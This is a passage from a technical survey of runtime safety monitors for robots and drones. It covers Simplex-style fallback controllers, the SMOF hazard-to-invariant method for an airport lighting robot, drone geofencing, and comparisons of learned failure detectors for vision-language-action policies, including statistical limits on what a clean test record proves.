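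The Boeing 777 uses this principle. Its normal flight-control software is sophisticated and was new when the aircraft was developed. Its secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, and those laws had been in use for more than 25 years by 2008. When the normal controller is flying the aircraft, the aircraft should stay within conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

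A second complex controller might seem safer than a simple one, since two sophisticated programs are unlikely to contain the same mistakes. But building several takes more resources. Suppose one team could write a controller that works for a whole flight with probability 0.95. With the same budget split between three teams, each controller might work with probability $r = 0.8$. If the aircraft follows the majority and the controllers fail independently, the system works with probability

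$$3r^2 - 2r^3 = 0.896,$$

which is worse than the single controller. The figures are invented, but they illustrate a point from Sha's earlier work that Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarizes: splitting resources between different designs can raise or lower reliability, and a simple, reliable core matters more than variety.

According to Sha, engineers who rely on the simple controller to protect the aircraft have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switch, that the simple controller always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite the faults they have planned for.

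### How early the monitor must act

The distance at which a monitor has to act depends on how quickly the system can stop. Suppose a wheeled robot must come to a halt before a person walking towards it reaches it. Let $v$ be the robot's speed, $w$ the person's speed, $a$ the robot's deceleration when it brakes, $t_r$ the delay before the brakes take effect, and $e$ the largest error in the measured distance. The monitor must act when the person is no closer than

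$$d = \left(v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right) + w\left(t_r + \frac{v}{a}\right) + e.$$

The first bracket is the distance the robot travels before it stops, and the next term is the distance the person walks in that time. The table uses a walking speed of 1.4 m/s (about 5 km/h) and invented values for the robot: a deceleration of 1 m/s², a delay of 0.3 seconds and a measurement error of 0.1 m. The delay includes the time between two sensor readings because the person may come too close just after a reading.

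| Robot's speed | Robot travels | Person walks | Monitor must act at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s | 0.46 m | 1.40 m | 1.96 m |
| 1.4 m/s | 1.40 m | 2.38 m | 3.88 m |
| 2.8 m/s | 4.76 m | 4.34 m | 9.20 m |

A robot that always stopped for people within 3.88 m would be safe at any speed up to 1.4 m/s, but at 0.7 m/s it would stop for many people who were still at a safe distance. Adjusting the stopping threshold to the current speed avoids these needless stops, but the monitor then needs a reliable speed measurement.

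The distance also depends on assumptions about the surroundings. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, a robot moving at 1.4 m/s needs 6.82 m, so a monitor that acts at 3.88 m is too late. The designer can assume the worst floor the robot might meet, but the robot will then make more needless stops on dry floors. A robot holding a full container may also need extra time to put it down, as in the example by Tsai and colleagues.

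### From a hazard analysis to safety rules

SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework, is a systematic method for choosing the limits, margins and responses, developed at LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse, France. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) applies it to a robot that measures the brightness of airport runway lights. The French company Sterela was developing the robot to replace people, who usually do this work between 1 and 4 a.m. and can strain their eyes looking at bright lights in the dark. The robot's operator stands at the end of the runway with a tablet and cannot see the robot.

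The method starts with a hazard analysis. The engineers describe each step of a mission, such as "the operator loads the map", and combine it with guide words such as "no" and "other than". With "other than", they consider that the operator might load the wrong map, so the robot could plan a route through a forbidden area. For the airport robot, this produced 1,623 possible deviations. Of these, 97 had harmful effects, and the engineers grouped the dangers into ten hazards.

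The monitor was responsible for only four of the ten hazards: driving too fast, blocking the runway when a plane needs to land, entering a forbidden area, and hitting an obstacle. Operating rules covered five others. For example, the control tower must confirm which runway the robot will check, so that it doesn't drive onto one that is open to planes. The robot's mechanical design had to address the remaining hazard, debris falling from the robot.

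The engineers then turn each of the monitor's hazards into an invariant, which in SMOF means a limit that measurable quantities must always stay within. They add a margin so that the monitor acts before the robot reaches the limit. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems*, an earlier paper on the method, gives the example of a robot that must stay below 3 m/s and brakes when it exceeds 2 m/s. Speeds between 2 and 3 m/s are warning states, from which the robot could soon violate the invariant.

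Braking is an intervention, an action the monitor can take to keep the robot from crossing the limit. The model also specifies when each intervention works. The brakes are certain to prevent a violation only if the monitor applies them as soon as the robot enters the warning range, because a moment later the speed might already be 2.99 m/s.

A program then searches for interventions to assign to the warning states so that the model has two properties:

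$$\mathsf{AG}\,\lnot\,\mathit{catastrophe} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\,s.$$

The formula on the left means that the robot never crosses the limit in any possible future. The formula on the right must hold for every state $s$ within the limit, and means that the robot can always reach $s$ from its current state. This rules out solutions such as keeping the brakes on permanently. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* explains that a mobile robot must always be able to return to states in which it moves.

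Rules that work separately can conflict. Masson describes a car with one rule to brake when the car in front is too close and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. In heavy traffic, both could apply at once. SMOF therefore combines the models for all the limits and checks that the monitor never triggers two interventions that the engineers have listed as incompatible. It also rechecks that the robot can reach the states it needs, since an intervention for one limit may interfere with another part of the task.

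### Measuring lights without hitting them

Avoiding collisions was the hardest problem for the airport robot because its task requires it to approach obstacles. It carries its light sensor on an arm at its side and has to move the sensor over each light with a gap of 15 to 20 cm. Stopping for every nearby obstacle would prevent collisions with the lights but also keep the robot from measuring them.

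Two laser scanners at the bottom of the robot could detect a nearby object but not its height, so they couldn't distinguish a light from a person. A third scanner, placed higher up on the arm, solved this problem. If a low scanner detects an object and the high one doesn't, the object is short enough to pass under the sensor.

The monitor also needed another intervention besides stopping. After several rounds of discussion with Sterela's engineers, Masson added one that prevents the robot from turning right, towards the lights. The final rules were:

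- If a tall obstacle is close, stop.
- If a low obstacle is close to the sensor arm, do not turn any further towards it.

SMOF's search found these rules in a simplified model with one obstacle and 16 warning states. In a more realistic model with several obstacles and 94 warning states, the search could not find a solution in a reasonable time. A faster version finished in four minutes without finding one. Masson therefore wrote the rules into the larger model by hand, and a verification program confirmed that they were safe and still allowed the robot to work. The rules for all four hazards also passed the conflict check.

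The result supports using formal verification even where the automatic search fails, because checking a proposed set of rules takes much less computation than finding one. However, the verification covers only the model, which assumes that all low obstacles are stationary, like runway lights, although some, such as hedgehogs, can move.

### Safe operations with unsafe aircraft

Aviation has adopted a similar architecture, which ASTM International describes in its standard F3269-21. A safety monitor watches a complex function, such as a neural network that steers a drone, and switches to a recovery function when it detects a violation. The recovery function must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that its developers worked with acceptable rigour. The standard also covers whether the monitor and the recovery functions together handle all the critical tasks.

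*A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* (Schirmer, Torens and colleagues) explains why such monitors remain necessary even with careful development. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning includes safety assessments and requirements for the training process, but these cannot fully guarantee that a learned component is safe. The guidance therefore also calls for monitoring the component's inputs and outputs for unsafe actions.

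They arrange the possible conditions in five levels:

| Level | What the monitor checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One component | The laser scanner produces a value every second |
| System | Components that work together | Laser and camera data arrive no more than 100 ms apart |
| Aircraft | Several systems | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second |
| Mission | The task | The aircraft reaches A, then B, before it reaches G |
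| Operation | The rules for the flight | If an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the aircraft lands safely within 30 seconds |

A safety argument can also cover the whole operation, not only the aircraft. Schirmer and colleagues describe a camera drone that falls out of the sky once every thousand hours. The drone is not safe enough to certify as an aircraft, but the operation may be safe if it flies only over unpopulated areas. SORA, a method European regulators accept for assessing the risk of drone flights, uses this reasoning. The assessment covers the number of people on the ground and the amount of air traffic, as well as the drone itself.

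In a hypothetical example, a falling drone has a 1 in 10 chance of hitting somebody over a busy street and a 1 in 100,000 chance over farmland. If the drone falls once per thousand flight hours, it would hit somebody about once every 10,000 flight hours over the street and once every 100 million over farmland. Moving the flight to farmland reduces the risk by a factor of 10,000, even though the drone falls just as often.

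The argument works only if the drone stays over the farmland, so the most important condition is a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross. The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the boundary, just as the wheeled robot has to brake before it reaches a person. Schirmer's flight tests included such a condition. The monitor does not have to recognize the drone's many possible faults, as long as the recovery function works despite them.

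### Safe systems that fail at their task

A system can stay within every safety limit and still be useless. When the airport robot gets close to a forbidden area, its monitor stops it, and the rules then keep it from moving again. Somebody has to walk down the runway in the dark to move it, so a small navigation error can end the night's work. SMOF's search initially found no solution for this hazard because the robot could no longer reach every permitted state. Masson had to relax the requirement so that each state only had to be reachable from the robot's starting point.

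Better interventions can avoid some of this loss. *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a factory robot with an arm on a mobile platform. One safety limit was that the robot must not extend its arm while driving fast. As Masson explains, a monitor that could only brake would have to keep the robot slow even when the arm was folded. If the monitor could also block the arm from extending, the robot could drive fast with the arm folded and extend it when driving slowly. But every additional intervention has to work reliably, which can require new hardware or carefully verified software.

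Supporters can also reply that a designer can supplement the safety limits with a hierarchy of general and specific monitors, like the one in Fernández and Simmons's *Robust execution monitoring for navigation plans* (1998).

Suppose a robot has to drive down a corridor. A general monitor might raise an alarm if the robot advances less than 1 m in 30 seconds. It would detect the lack of progress if a loose carpet tile jammed the wheels, even though nobody wrote a condition about carpets. A more specific monitor might detect a closed door within half a second, so the robot could look for another route without waiting the full 30 seconds.

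Safety limits and progress conditions can also trigger different responses. A robot that is about to hit somebody should brake immediately, whereas one that has made no progress can usually try another route or call for help. A designer can therefore combine a few strict safety limits with a general progress condition whose false alarms do little harm. This combination still misses some task failures, such as when a drone stays inside its geofence and makes good progress toward the wrong house.

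### Limits that the robot cannot sense

A monitor can enforce a limit only if it can measure how close the system is to crossing that limit. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping centre in California failed to detect a toddler who had fallen over and drove into him. A rule to stop for people would not have helped. Similarly, the airport robot couldn't tell a person from a light before it got its third scanner.

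Engineers can sometimes replace a limit with one that is easier to measure. For example, an airport robot must not block the runway when a plane needs to make an emergency landing. The robot was originally supposed to drive away by itself, but it lacked the reliable navigation system, reliable motors and precise measurement of battery charge that this required. Masson proposed that the operator should fetch the robot instead. The operator then needs to know where it is, so the invariant became that the robot must not move while its communication link is down. The monitor can measure how long the link has been down and whether the robot is moving, and it stops the robot as soon as the link goes down.

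This is a good solution, but safety now depends partly on a person reaching the robot in time. The engineers also changed a limit on the factory robot to suit its monitor. The robot must not tilt an open box too far, because the parts inside could fall out. The monitor could stop the arm from turning but could not stop the gripper from picking up a box that was already tilted. The engineers therefore allowed tilting in the storage area, where parts would fall only a short way. Another version kept the original limit by letting the monitor lock the gripper.

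The monitor's measurements should also not depend on the part that may fail. If the operator loads the wrong map into the robot and the monitor uses the same map, both will have the forbidden area in the wrong place. The hazard analysis for the airport robot therefore recommended marking the forbidden areas so that the robot could detect them even with the wrong map.

### When no fallback is safe

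Simplex requires a state from which the simple controller can keep the system safe, and some systems do not always have one. A wheeled robot can usually stop, although stopping can do harm if the robot has trapped someone against a wall. A helicopter that cuts its engine in mid-air falls, and a lunar lander near the end of its descent cannot wait long for someone to diagnose a fault, because it will run out of fuel.

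One way to deal with this is to prepare better fallbacks. Masson describes a helicopter system for which engineers calculated a set of emergency trajectories before the flight. In an emergency, the safety system chooses one of them instead of planning a new route. The engineers therefore have to certify the part of the system that follows the trajectory, but not the whole planner. In another proposal, the normal controller first attempts a gentle stop, and a hard stop follows if the system has not reached a safe state. The hard stop has to be independent of the normal controller because that controller may have failed.

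The monitor can also check that a fallback is still available. One condition in Schirmer and colleagues' collection requires at least two emergency options to remain possible at the current rate of battery use. Suppose a drone can return home, land in a nearby field or land on a particular roof. If flying into a headwind uses so much power that only the roof remains within reach, the monitor raises an alarm while the drone can still land there. AESOP, the system that slows a drone down while a language model evaluates the drone's options, applies the same principle over a few seconds.

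Operators can also make a crude fallback acceptable by limiting where a poorly understood system operates. Cutting a drone's motors would be dangerous over a busy street, but over empty farmland it may destroy only the drone. Some missions can't be limited this way, because a drone that carries medicine to injured people has to fly where they are, and a lander has to finish its descent to the Moon. For those parts of a mission, no simple controller can make up for a mistake in the complex one, so engineers have to make the complex controller itself reliable enough.

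## How well monitors catch failures nobody foresaw

A safe fallback helps only if the monitor raises an alarm, and monitors are most likely to miss failures their designers did not anticipate. A failure is unanticipated if the designers did not describe that kind of failure and no training example showed one.

Every approach has some chance of catching a failure nobody foresaw. A hand-written condition that checks the load on the drone's cable detects a failed pickup whatever the cause. A detector trained on good deliveries may flag a crushed box. But it also flags the first snow, because it has learned only what is usual and can't tell which unusual events are harmful. Some researchers therefore train detectors on failures as well as successes. They argue that failures have enough in common for a detector to recognise new ones.

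### Learning from failures at other tasks

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) argues that a detector that treats everything unfamiliar as a failure would raise alarms during many good attempts by vision-language-action models, because people often give these models instructions that were not in their training. Nobody can collect failures for every new instruction in advance, so the paper's detector, also called SAFE, learns from failures at some tasks and then monitors the model on others.

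SAFE uses the policy's activations, which are the numbers its network calculates on the way from the camera image to the movement. It works as follows:

1. At each moment $t$, SAFE takes the activations from the network's last layer and combines them into one list, $e_t$.
2. A small network $g$ and a squashing function $\sigma$ turn this list into a number between 0 and 1.
3. SAFE adds up these numbers over the attempt so far: $s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$.
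4. It raises an alarm when $s_t$ exceeds a threshold that conformal calibration sets from successful attempts.

Training requires only knowing whether each attempt succeeded or failed. It raises the numbers at every moment of a failed attempt and lowers them at every moment of a successful one. A second version replaces the sum with a network with memory.

The idea came from plotting the activations of one policy, π0-FAST, during ten simulated household tasks. When the policy was failing, its activations fell in the same region of the plot, whatever the task. In one attempt, they moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot.

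The researchers trained SAFE on some tasks and held out others for testing. They used four combinations of policy and simulator, plus a physical robot arm that attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth. The arm succeeded 30 times and failed 30 times at each task. In one simulator, failed attempts always ran longer than successful ones, so the researchers scored all attempts at a task over the same length of time.

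The table shows the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Seen" means new attempts at the training tasks, and "unseen" means tasks left out of training.

| Detector | Learned from failures? | Simulation, seen | Simulation, unseen | Robot, seen | Robot, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, sum | Yes | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SAFE, memory | Yes | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Similarity to stored activations | Yes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
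| logpZO, adapted | Yes | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| STAC, one sample | No | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | No | 0.71 | 0.71 | Not tested | Not tested |

FAIL-Detect's score, logpZO, normally learns only from successes, but Gu and colleagues trained a second copy on failures and used the difference between the two. So the last two rows give the fair comparison with detectors that never learned from failures.

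SAFE does better than both, but its lead shrinks on unseen tasks. STAC, which checks whether a policy's successive plans agree, does not work with one of the four simulated policies. On the other three, SAFE's first version scores 0.84 to STAC's 0.74 on seen tasks and 0.80 to 0.74 on unseen ones. In two of the four simulated settings, the best detector on unseen tasks was one trained without any examples of failure. Its lead over SAFE was less than 0.02, much smaller than the variation between choices of unseen tasks.

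The drop on the physical robot is more serious, since an AUROC of 0.64 is not much better than guessing. Gu and colleagues suggest that the robot's tasks were more diverse, so its failures had less in common.

The researchers tested the detectors on tasks left out of training, but they did not leave out kinds of failure. In simulation, π0-FAST mostly failed by moving its arm erratically into odd positions, and another policy, OpenVLA, mostly froze or shook. A detector that has learned what a frozen arm looks like during one task may well recognise one during another. The results therefore support the claim that detectors carry over to new tasks, at least in simulation, but are much weaker evidence that they catch new kinds of failure.

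SAFE also flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures in one simulator after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved. Its score at that point most likely reflects how hard the starting situation is for the policy. This early warning is useful, but it does not show that SAFE would notice a new kind of mistake later.

### From simulation to a physical robot

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* tests the claim under a wider range of conditions. Its system, MIND, also uses activations, but first rewrites them as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. MIND names a feature if a recorded fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active. For example, one feature might rarely be active except when the gripper is about to close. The monitor tracks which named features are active, what fraction of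 the recent past each was active, and how often each switched on and off. It learns from successful and failed attempts how to weigh these measurements.

| Test | Main monitor | Best variant | Monitor using all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks (simulated) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks (simulated) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks (simulated) | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
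| π0.5, four tasks (simulated) | 0.99 | Not reported | 0.99 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot (simulated) | 0.58 | Not reported | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell (simulated) | 0.72 | Not reported | 0.63 |
| π0.5, pot and lid on a stove (physical) | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, stacking cups (physical) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The figures are AUROCs. The near-perfect result on the Spatial tasks is impressive because the test included new starting positions and a task that was new to MIND. But a monitor that used all the activations, with no named features, did equally well, so failures on these tasks may simply be easy to recognise.

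The pot and bell results are lower partly because the researchers scored only the first few frames, so that the monitor could not infer the outcome from the length of an attempt. Of the 91 failures with the pot, 58 happened after both arms had grasped it, too late to appear in the frames the monitor could use.

On the physical robot, the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA in simulation. The small number of attempts was probably not the main problem, because the median AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00 when the researchers cut the simulated data to the same number of attempts.

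These short recordings also help explain why, in the task of stacking two cups inside a third, the best monitor caught all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first. According to the study, the attempts that failed on the first cup ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned.

Failing on the first cup was not a new kind of failure. The researchers tested each attempt with a monitor trained on all the others, so the training data always included at least three other such failures. A few examples of a failure are evidently not enough if each example stops almost as soon as the failure begins.

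### Finding the moment of failure

A robot may do most of a failed attempt correctly. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that grasps a carrot properly and then fails to put it in a bowl. SAFE's training treats the good grasp as part of the failure, which may lead the detector to treat good grasps as signs of failure. Park, Li and colleagues try to avoid this by comparing only the most alarming moment of each attempt.

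Let $M_f$ be the highest score during a failed attempt and $M_s$ the highest score during a successful one. Training reduces the penalty

$$L = \max(0,\; m - M_f + M_s),$$

where $m$ is the gap that the designer wants between the two. If $m = 1$, $M_f = 0.7$ and $M_s = 0.4$, the penalty is 0.7. To lower it, training raises the peak of the failed attempt or lowers the peak of the successful one. The other moments of the failed attempt do not affect this penalty, so the detector can give the good grasp a low score. A second penalty encourages the scores after the sharpest rise to be higher than those before it.

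When the researchers instead applied the same label to every moment, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points. The next table compares their detector's balanced accuracy with that of the better version of SAFE and, in each test, the best method that had not learned from failures.

| Test | Hide-and-Seek, seen | Hide-and-Seek, unseen | SAFE, seen | SAFE, unseen | Best without failures, unseen |
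|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (simulated) | 85.2% | 83.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% | 67.1% |
| π0 (simulated) | 88.5% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 80.1% | 73.2% |
| π0.5 (simulated) | 85.6% | 71.3% | 78.8% | 64.1% | 59.1% |
| π0.5, cubes (physical) | 96.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% | 79.7% | Not tested |
| π0.5, kitchen (physical) | 96.8% | 97.2% | 78.4% | 87.8% | Not tested |

This is better evidence than SAFE's that a detector can work on new tasks, especially because it includes a physical robot. The results still vary a lot. In the third test, the detector scored 14 points lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones. In the kitchen test, both detectors did better on the unseen tasks, perhaps because those were easier to judge.

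Park and colleagues also tested on held-out tasks, so the failures may again have been familiar ones in a new setting. Their method assumes that every failed attempt contains a moment more alarming than any moment of a successful one. That assumption may not hold when a drone smoothly delivers a box to the wrong house.

### Different monitors on the same attempts

Results are hard to compare across papers because a monitor may look good only on an easy test. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, ran several kinds of monitor on the same attempts. Their own monitor, ReAP, does not use the policy's activations. One part learns from successes and failures to estimate the risk from the current camera images. The other predicts how the policy's proposed movements will change the scene, and estimates the risk of that predicted scene before the robot moves. ReAP raises an alarm if either risk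 is too high.

The table shows balanced accuracy in four simulated settings, each with a different policy. In this comparison, logpZO and RND learned only from successes. RND uses two networks to measure unfamiliarity, as FIPER does.

| Monitor | Learned from failures? | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | Yes | 77.0% | 86.5% | 78.5% | 77.9% |
| SAFE, sum | Yes | 68.7% | 86.9% | 66.8% | 55.9% |
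| SAFE, memory | Yes | 52.8% | 87.1% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| FIPER | No | 80.8% | 86.6% | 81.5% | 59.7% |
| RND | No | 71.5% | 87.4% | 73.3% | 58.5% |
| logpZO | No | 53.1% | 86.2% | 77.5% | 56.1% |
| STAC | No | Not tested | 57.8% | 55.4% | 50.6% |

In three of the four settings, the most accurate monitor had not been trained on any failures. This weakens the claim that detectors need examples of failure. The comparison should have favoured SAFE and ReAP, because they were trained on failures from the same policies and simulators as the test failures.

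However, accuracy doesn't measure how early the alarms came. If a miss counts as 100%, FIPER's alarms for OpenVLA came on average 81% of the way through a failed attempt, compared with 33% for ReAP. ReAP did best in all four settings on a measure that also rewards early alarms. On a physical robot, it was slightly ahead or tied on accuracy in all three tasks. The best monitor trained only on successes was never more than five points behind, but a different monitor was best in each task, so a designer would have had to know in advance which to choose.

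Two further comparisons include general-purpose models. Liu and colleagues further trained RoboMeter, a vision-language model that estimates task progress, on their own attempts. Its balanced accuracy was within one point of ReAP's image detector for both policies tested, although it sometimes reported high progress in failed attempts. Park and colleagues used a vision-language model without such training and got 71%, compared with 84% for their own detector. They counted an attempt as failed if the model judged even one frame to be a failure, so a single mistake during a successful attempt caused a false alarm. Requiring several such judgements might have worked better.

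None of these comparisons includes hand-written conditions or conditions from a planner, and none isolates new kinds of failure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ReAP's performance in new settings may depend on which tasks and failures its training covered.

### What a clean record proves

A test can include only failures that somebody has collected, so even a larger one would not settle how well a monitor catches unforeseen failures. For example, the sparse-features study made π0.5 fail in simulation by moving objects up to 13 cm and rotating them up to 45 degrees. The AUROC of 0.99 therefore applies to failures with displaced objects, and does not show what the monitor would do if the gripper's rubber pads wore smooth or the camera lens steamed up.

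Even for failures of the right kind, a perfect record proves less than it may seem to. Suppose a monitor misses a share $p$ of failures. If the failures in a test are independent, the chance that it catches all $n$ of them is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 5\%$ and $n = 60$, this is $0.95^{60} \approx 4.6\%$. A monitor that misses one failure in 20 would therefore have a perfect record in about one such test in 22. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for $p$:

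$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Failures tested, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 failures, $3/n$ is a good approximation. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than one failure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 failures with no misses, which is feasible in simulation but would wear out most robots. The record must also include false alarms, because a monitor that raises an alarm on every attempt never misses a failure.

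The calculation assumes that the failures in the test come from the same source as those that occur in use. In the cup task, the monitor caught all six failures on the second cup but missed all four known failures on the first. If the researchers had recorded only failures on the second cup, the monitor would have had a perfect record. Catching sixty out of sixty failures on that cup would have lowered the bound on the miss rate from 39% to 4.9% without revealing anything about the first cup.

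The failures must also be independent. All 14 failures in the cup task came from one arrangement of the objects, so they are weaker evidence about other arrangements than 14 failures from 14 arrangements would be.

New kinds of failure can dominate the overall miss rate even if they are rare. Let $q$ be the share of failures in use that are of a new kind. The overall miss rate is

$$(1-q)\,p_{\text{old}} + q\,p_{\text{new}}.$$

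Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor misses 2% of failures of the kinds included in its test and all failures of new kinds. If one failure in ten is of a new kind, the monitor misses 11.8% of all failures, and most of those it misses are of new kinds.

Sampling from the right source helps, but the sample can still miss rare kinds of failure. If a kind makes up 1% of all failures, a random sample of 60 failures has about a 55% chance of missing it ($0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$).

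One remedy is to freeze the monitor's design and then record every failure during its first year of use. Some of these will be failures that nobody foresaw, so this is a more realistic test than any collection of failures made beforehand. But somebody has to notice the failures that the monitor misses, and the water-sampling drone's pump problem went unnoticed for hundreds of missions.

### Holding out whole kinds of failure

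Researchers can test for new kinds of failure more directly by hiding a known kind from the monitor. The failure is not new to the researchers, but it is new to the monitor. Such a test has four steps:

1. People sort the recorded failures into kinds, such as getting stuck, dropping an object and going for the wrong target.
2. The designer removes all failures of one kind, then trains the monitor and chooses its settings using the rest.
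3. A tester measures how many of the removed failures the monitor catches, and how many false alarms it raises.
4. They repeat this for each kind and compare the results with those of a monitor that learned from every kind.

The table shows what the results might look like. The figures are invented.

| Kind of failure | Caught after training on every kind | Caught when training left out this kind |
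|---|---|---|
| Getting stuck | 90% | 85% |
| Dropping an object | 92% | 70% |
| Going for the wrong target | 80% | 15% |

This monitor would recognise a stuck robot almost as well without examples as with them, but it would need examples to recognise a wrong target. The 57% average for hidden kinds of failure would not show this difference.

The result depends on how broadly the tester defines a kind of failure. The test is easy if training leaves out dropped cups but includes dropped mugs, and harder if it leaves out all dropped objects. The designer must not use the hidden failures to set the threshold or to pick the best of several monitors, since that lets information about them into the design.

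Testing a monitor on held-out tasks is only a rough substitute for testing it on unforeseen failures. A kind of failure is entirely new to the monitor only if it never occurs in the training tasks. Spilling, for example, would be new if pouring were held out and the robot could not spill anything in the other tasks. Training on known failures does not always help with new kinds, as Qi and colleagues noted about AHA.

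A monitor that learns only from successes sees no failures during training. FIPER's ordinary tests and the test of the small landing drone are therefore better evidence than SAFE's tests of how well monitors catch new kinds of failure. FIPER caught most failures in its ordinary tests but also raised many false alarms. The drone's learned rules revealed the problem in four of six unfamiliar situations.

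These results favour monitors trained on successes when failures are varied and hard to collect. Adding examples of failure is easier to justify when the same few failures recur, as the frozen and shaking arms did in simulation. A designer with such examples could train a second detector on them to recognise the recurring failures, and keep the detector trained only on successes because it might still catch a new one.

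### Shared blind spots

A monitor that uses the policy's own activations may be wrong at the same time as the policy. Suppose a robot fails to pick up a lid, but its policy's activations are the same as when it is holding one. The policy moves the empty hand to the pot, and the monitor cannot detect the failure, even though a person could see the lid lying on the table.

The sparse-features study found a mild form of this problem on the physical robot. Features that MIND had named for holding the lid were briefly active in attempts where the robot never grasped it. This mostly affected how the system explained failures. It confused attempts that never grasped the lid with attempts that grasped it but did not place it on the pot. The study does not report how many alarms the monitor missed for this reason.

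Other results from the same study suggest that such errors are uncommon. Simple classifiers trained on the activations predicted the true state of the robot and the objects, such as whether the hand was holding something, with a median AUROC above 0.99 across these facts on new attempts. The policy can therefore fail even though its network contains the correct information. In one simulated failure, the features for closing the gripper became active, but no feature for a successful grasp or lift did. A monitor can detect the failure from this mismatch even though the policy did not correct it.

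A weakness of that evidence is that most frames in the physical robot's attempts showed nothing wrong, because the operator stopped each failure so quickly. A classifier can be right about nearly all of these frames and still be wrong in the few seconds around a failure. A better test would compare the activations with the true state only during those seconds.

Comparisons with monitors that use the camera images directly are also inconclusive. Liu and colleagues found that, for OpenVLA, a detector using ordinary image features scored 0.635 on their measure of accurate and early alarms, slightly better than the 0.622 for SAFE, which used the policy's activations. Further training on failures raised the image-based detector's score to 0.671. We would expect this if the activations sometimes left out signs of trouble. But Park and colleagues got much better results than SAFE from the same kind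 of activations by changing the training, so SAFE's lower score may have little to do with what the policy misperceived.

Two monitors with different inputs would give some protection. Suppose each misses 10% of failures. Together they would miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same failures. The benefit depends on how often both miss the same failure, which cannot be calculated from each monitor's accuracy alone.

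Using images instead of activations also does not help if the problem is hidden from the camera. In three of the 11 failures with the lid, the robot's hand hid the lid from its single fixed camera, so even the system that labelled the recordings could not identify which kind of failure had happened. A monitor using the same camera would lack the same information, regardless of its training. The robot would need a second camera or a sensor in its hand to show whether it was holding the lid.

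## When an alarm is worth acting on

A second camera might show that the robot is no longer holding the lid, but the robot still has to choose a response. It could reach for the lid again, call somebody or carry on. The alarm is useful only if the response leaves the task, or the people nearby, better off than if the monitor had done nothing.

### Six possible responses

An autonomous system has roughly six ways to respond to an alarm. Each works only under certain conditions, so each requires the system to know different things about the failure.

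| Response | When it helps | What the system needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The problem is harmless, or the policy will correct it | How often such attempts still succeed |
| Retry the action | The action failed by chance | Whether the failed try changed anything important |
| Replan or switch method | The old approach cannot work from here | The current state of the world |
| Return to an earlier state | The robot can undo its last steps | Which earlier state was safe, and a safe way back |
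| Ask a person | It is safe to wait | How long it can wait, and whether anybody is free to answer |
| Stop | Carrying on would do harm or waste time | Whether stopping here is safe |

Suppose the drone's magnet fails to pick up a box. A retry will probably work if the magnet touched the box at a bad angle, but every retry will fail if somebody has tied the box to the ground. The load sensor gives the same reading in both cases, so a monitor that outputs only "failure" doesn't provide enough information to decide whether to retry. PLANEX chose its next action by testing which of its kernels was still true. Simplex doesn't need to choose because it always switches to the same simple controller.

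The cause of a failure matters just as much for coding agents, which are language-model programs that fix software bugs. An agent may fail because the bug is too hard, its model is too weak, or the run went badly. A retry can help after a bad run, and a stronger model can replace a weak one. If the bug is too hard for every available model, stopping at least saves computation. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

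Even an accurate estimate of failure risk may not be enough to choose a response. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) returned agents to the same point in a task and tried different actions from there. They found that intervening helped in some situations but not in others with the same risk. In simulated household tasks, a signal trained to predict failure led to a regret of 0.51, where regret is the value lost by not choosing the best action. Training the same estimator to predict the value of intervening instead reduced regret to 0.09. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems.

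### Restarting an attempt from the middle

On a physical robot, nobody can observe what would have happened if the robot had responded differently at the same moment. A simulator can show this by restoring that moment and trying again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, used this to test whether alarms from robot monitors are worth acting on. Their method has four steps:

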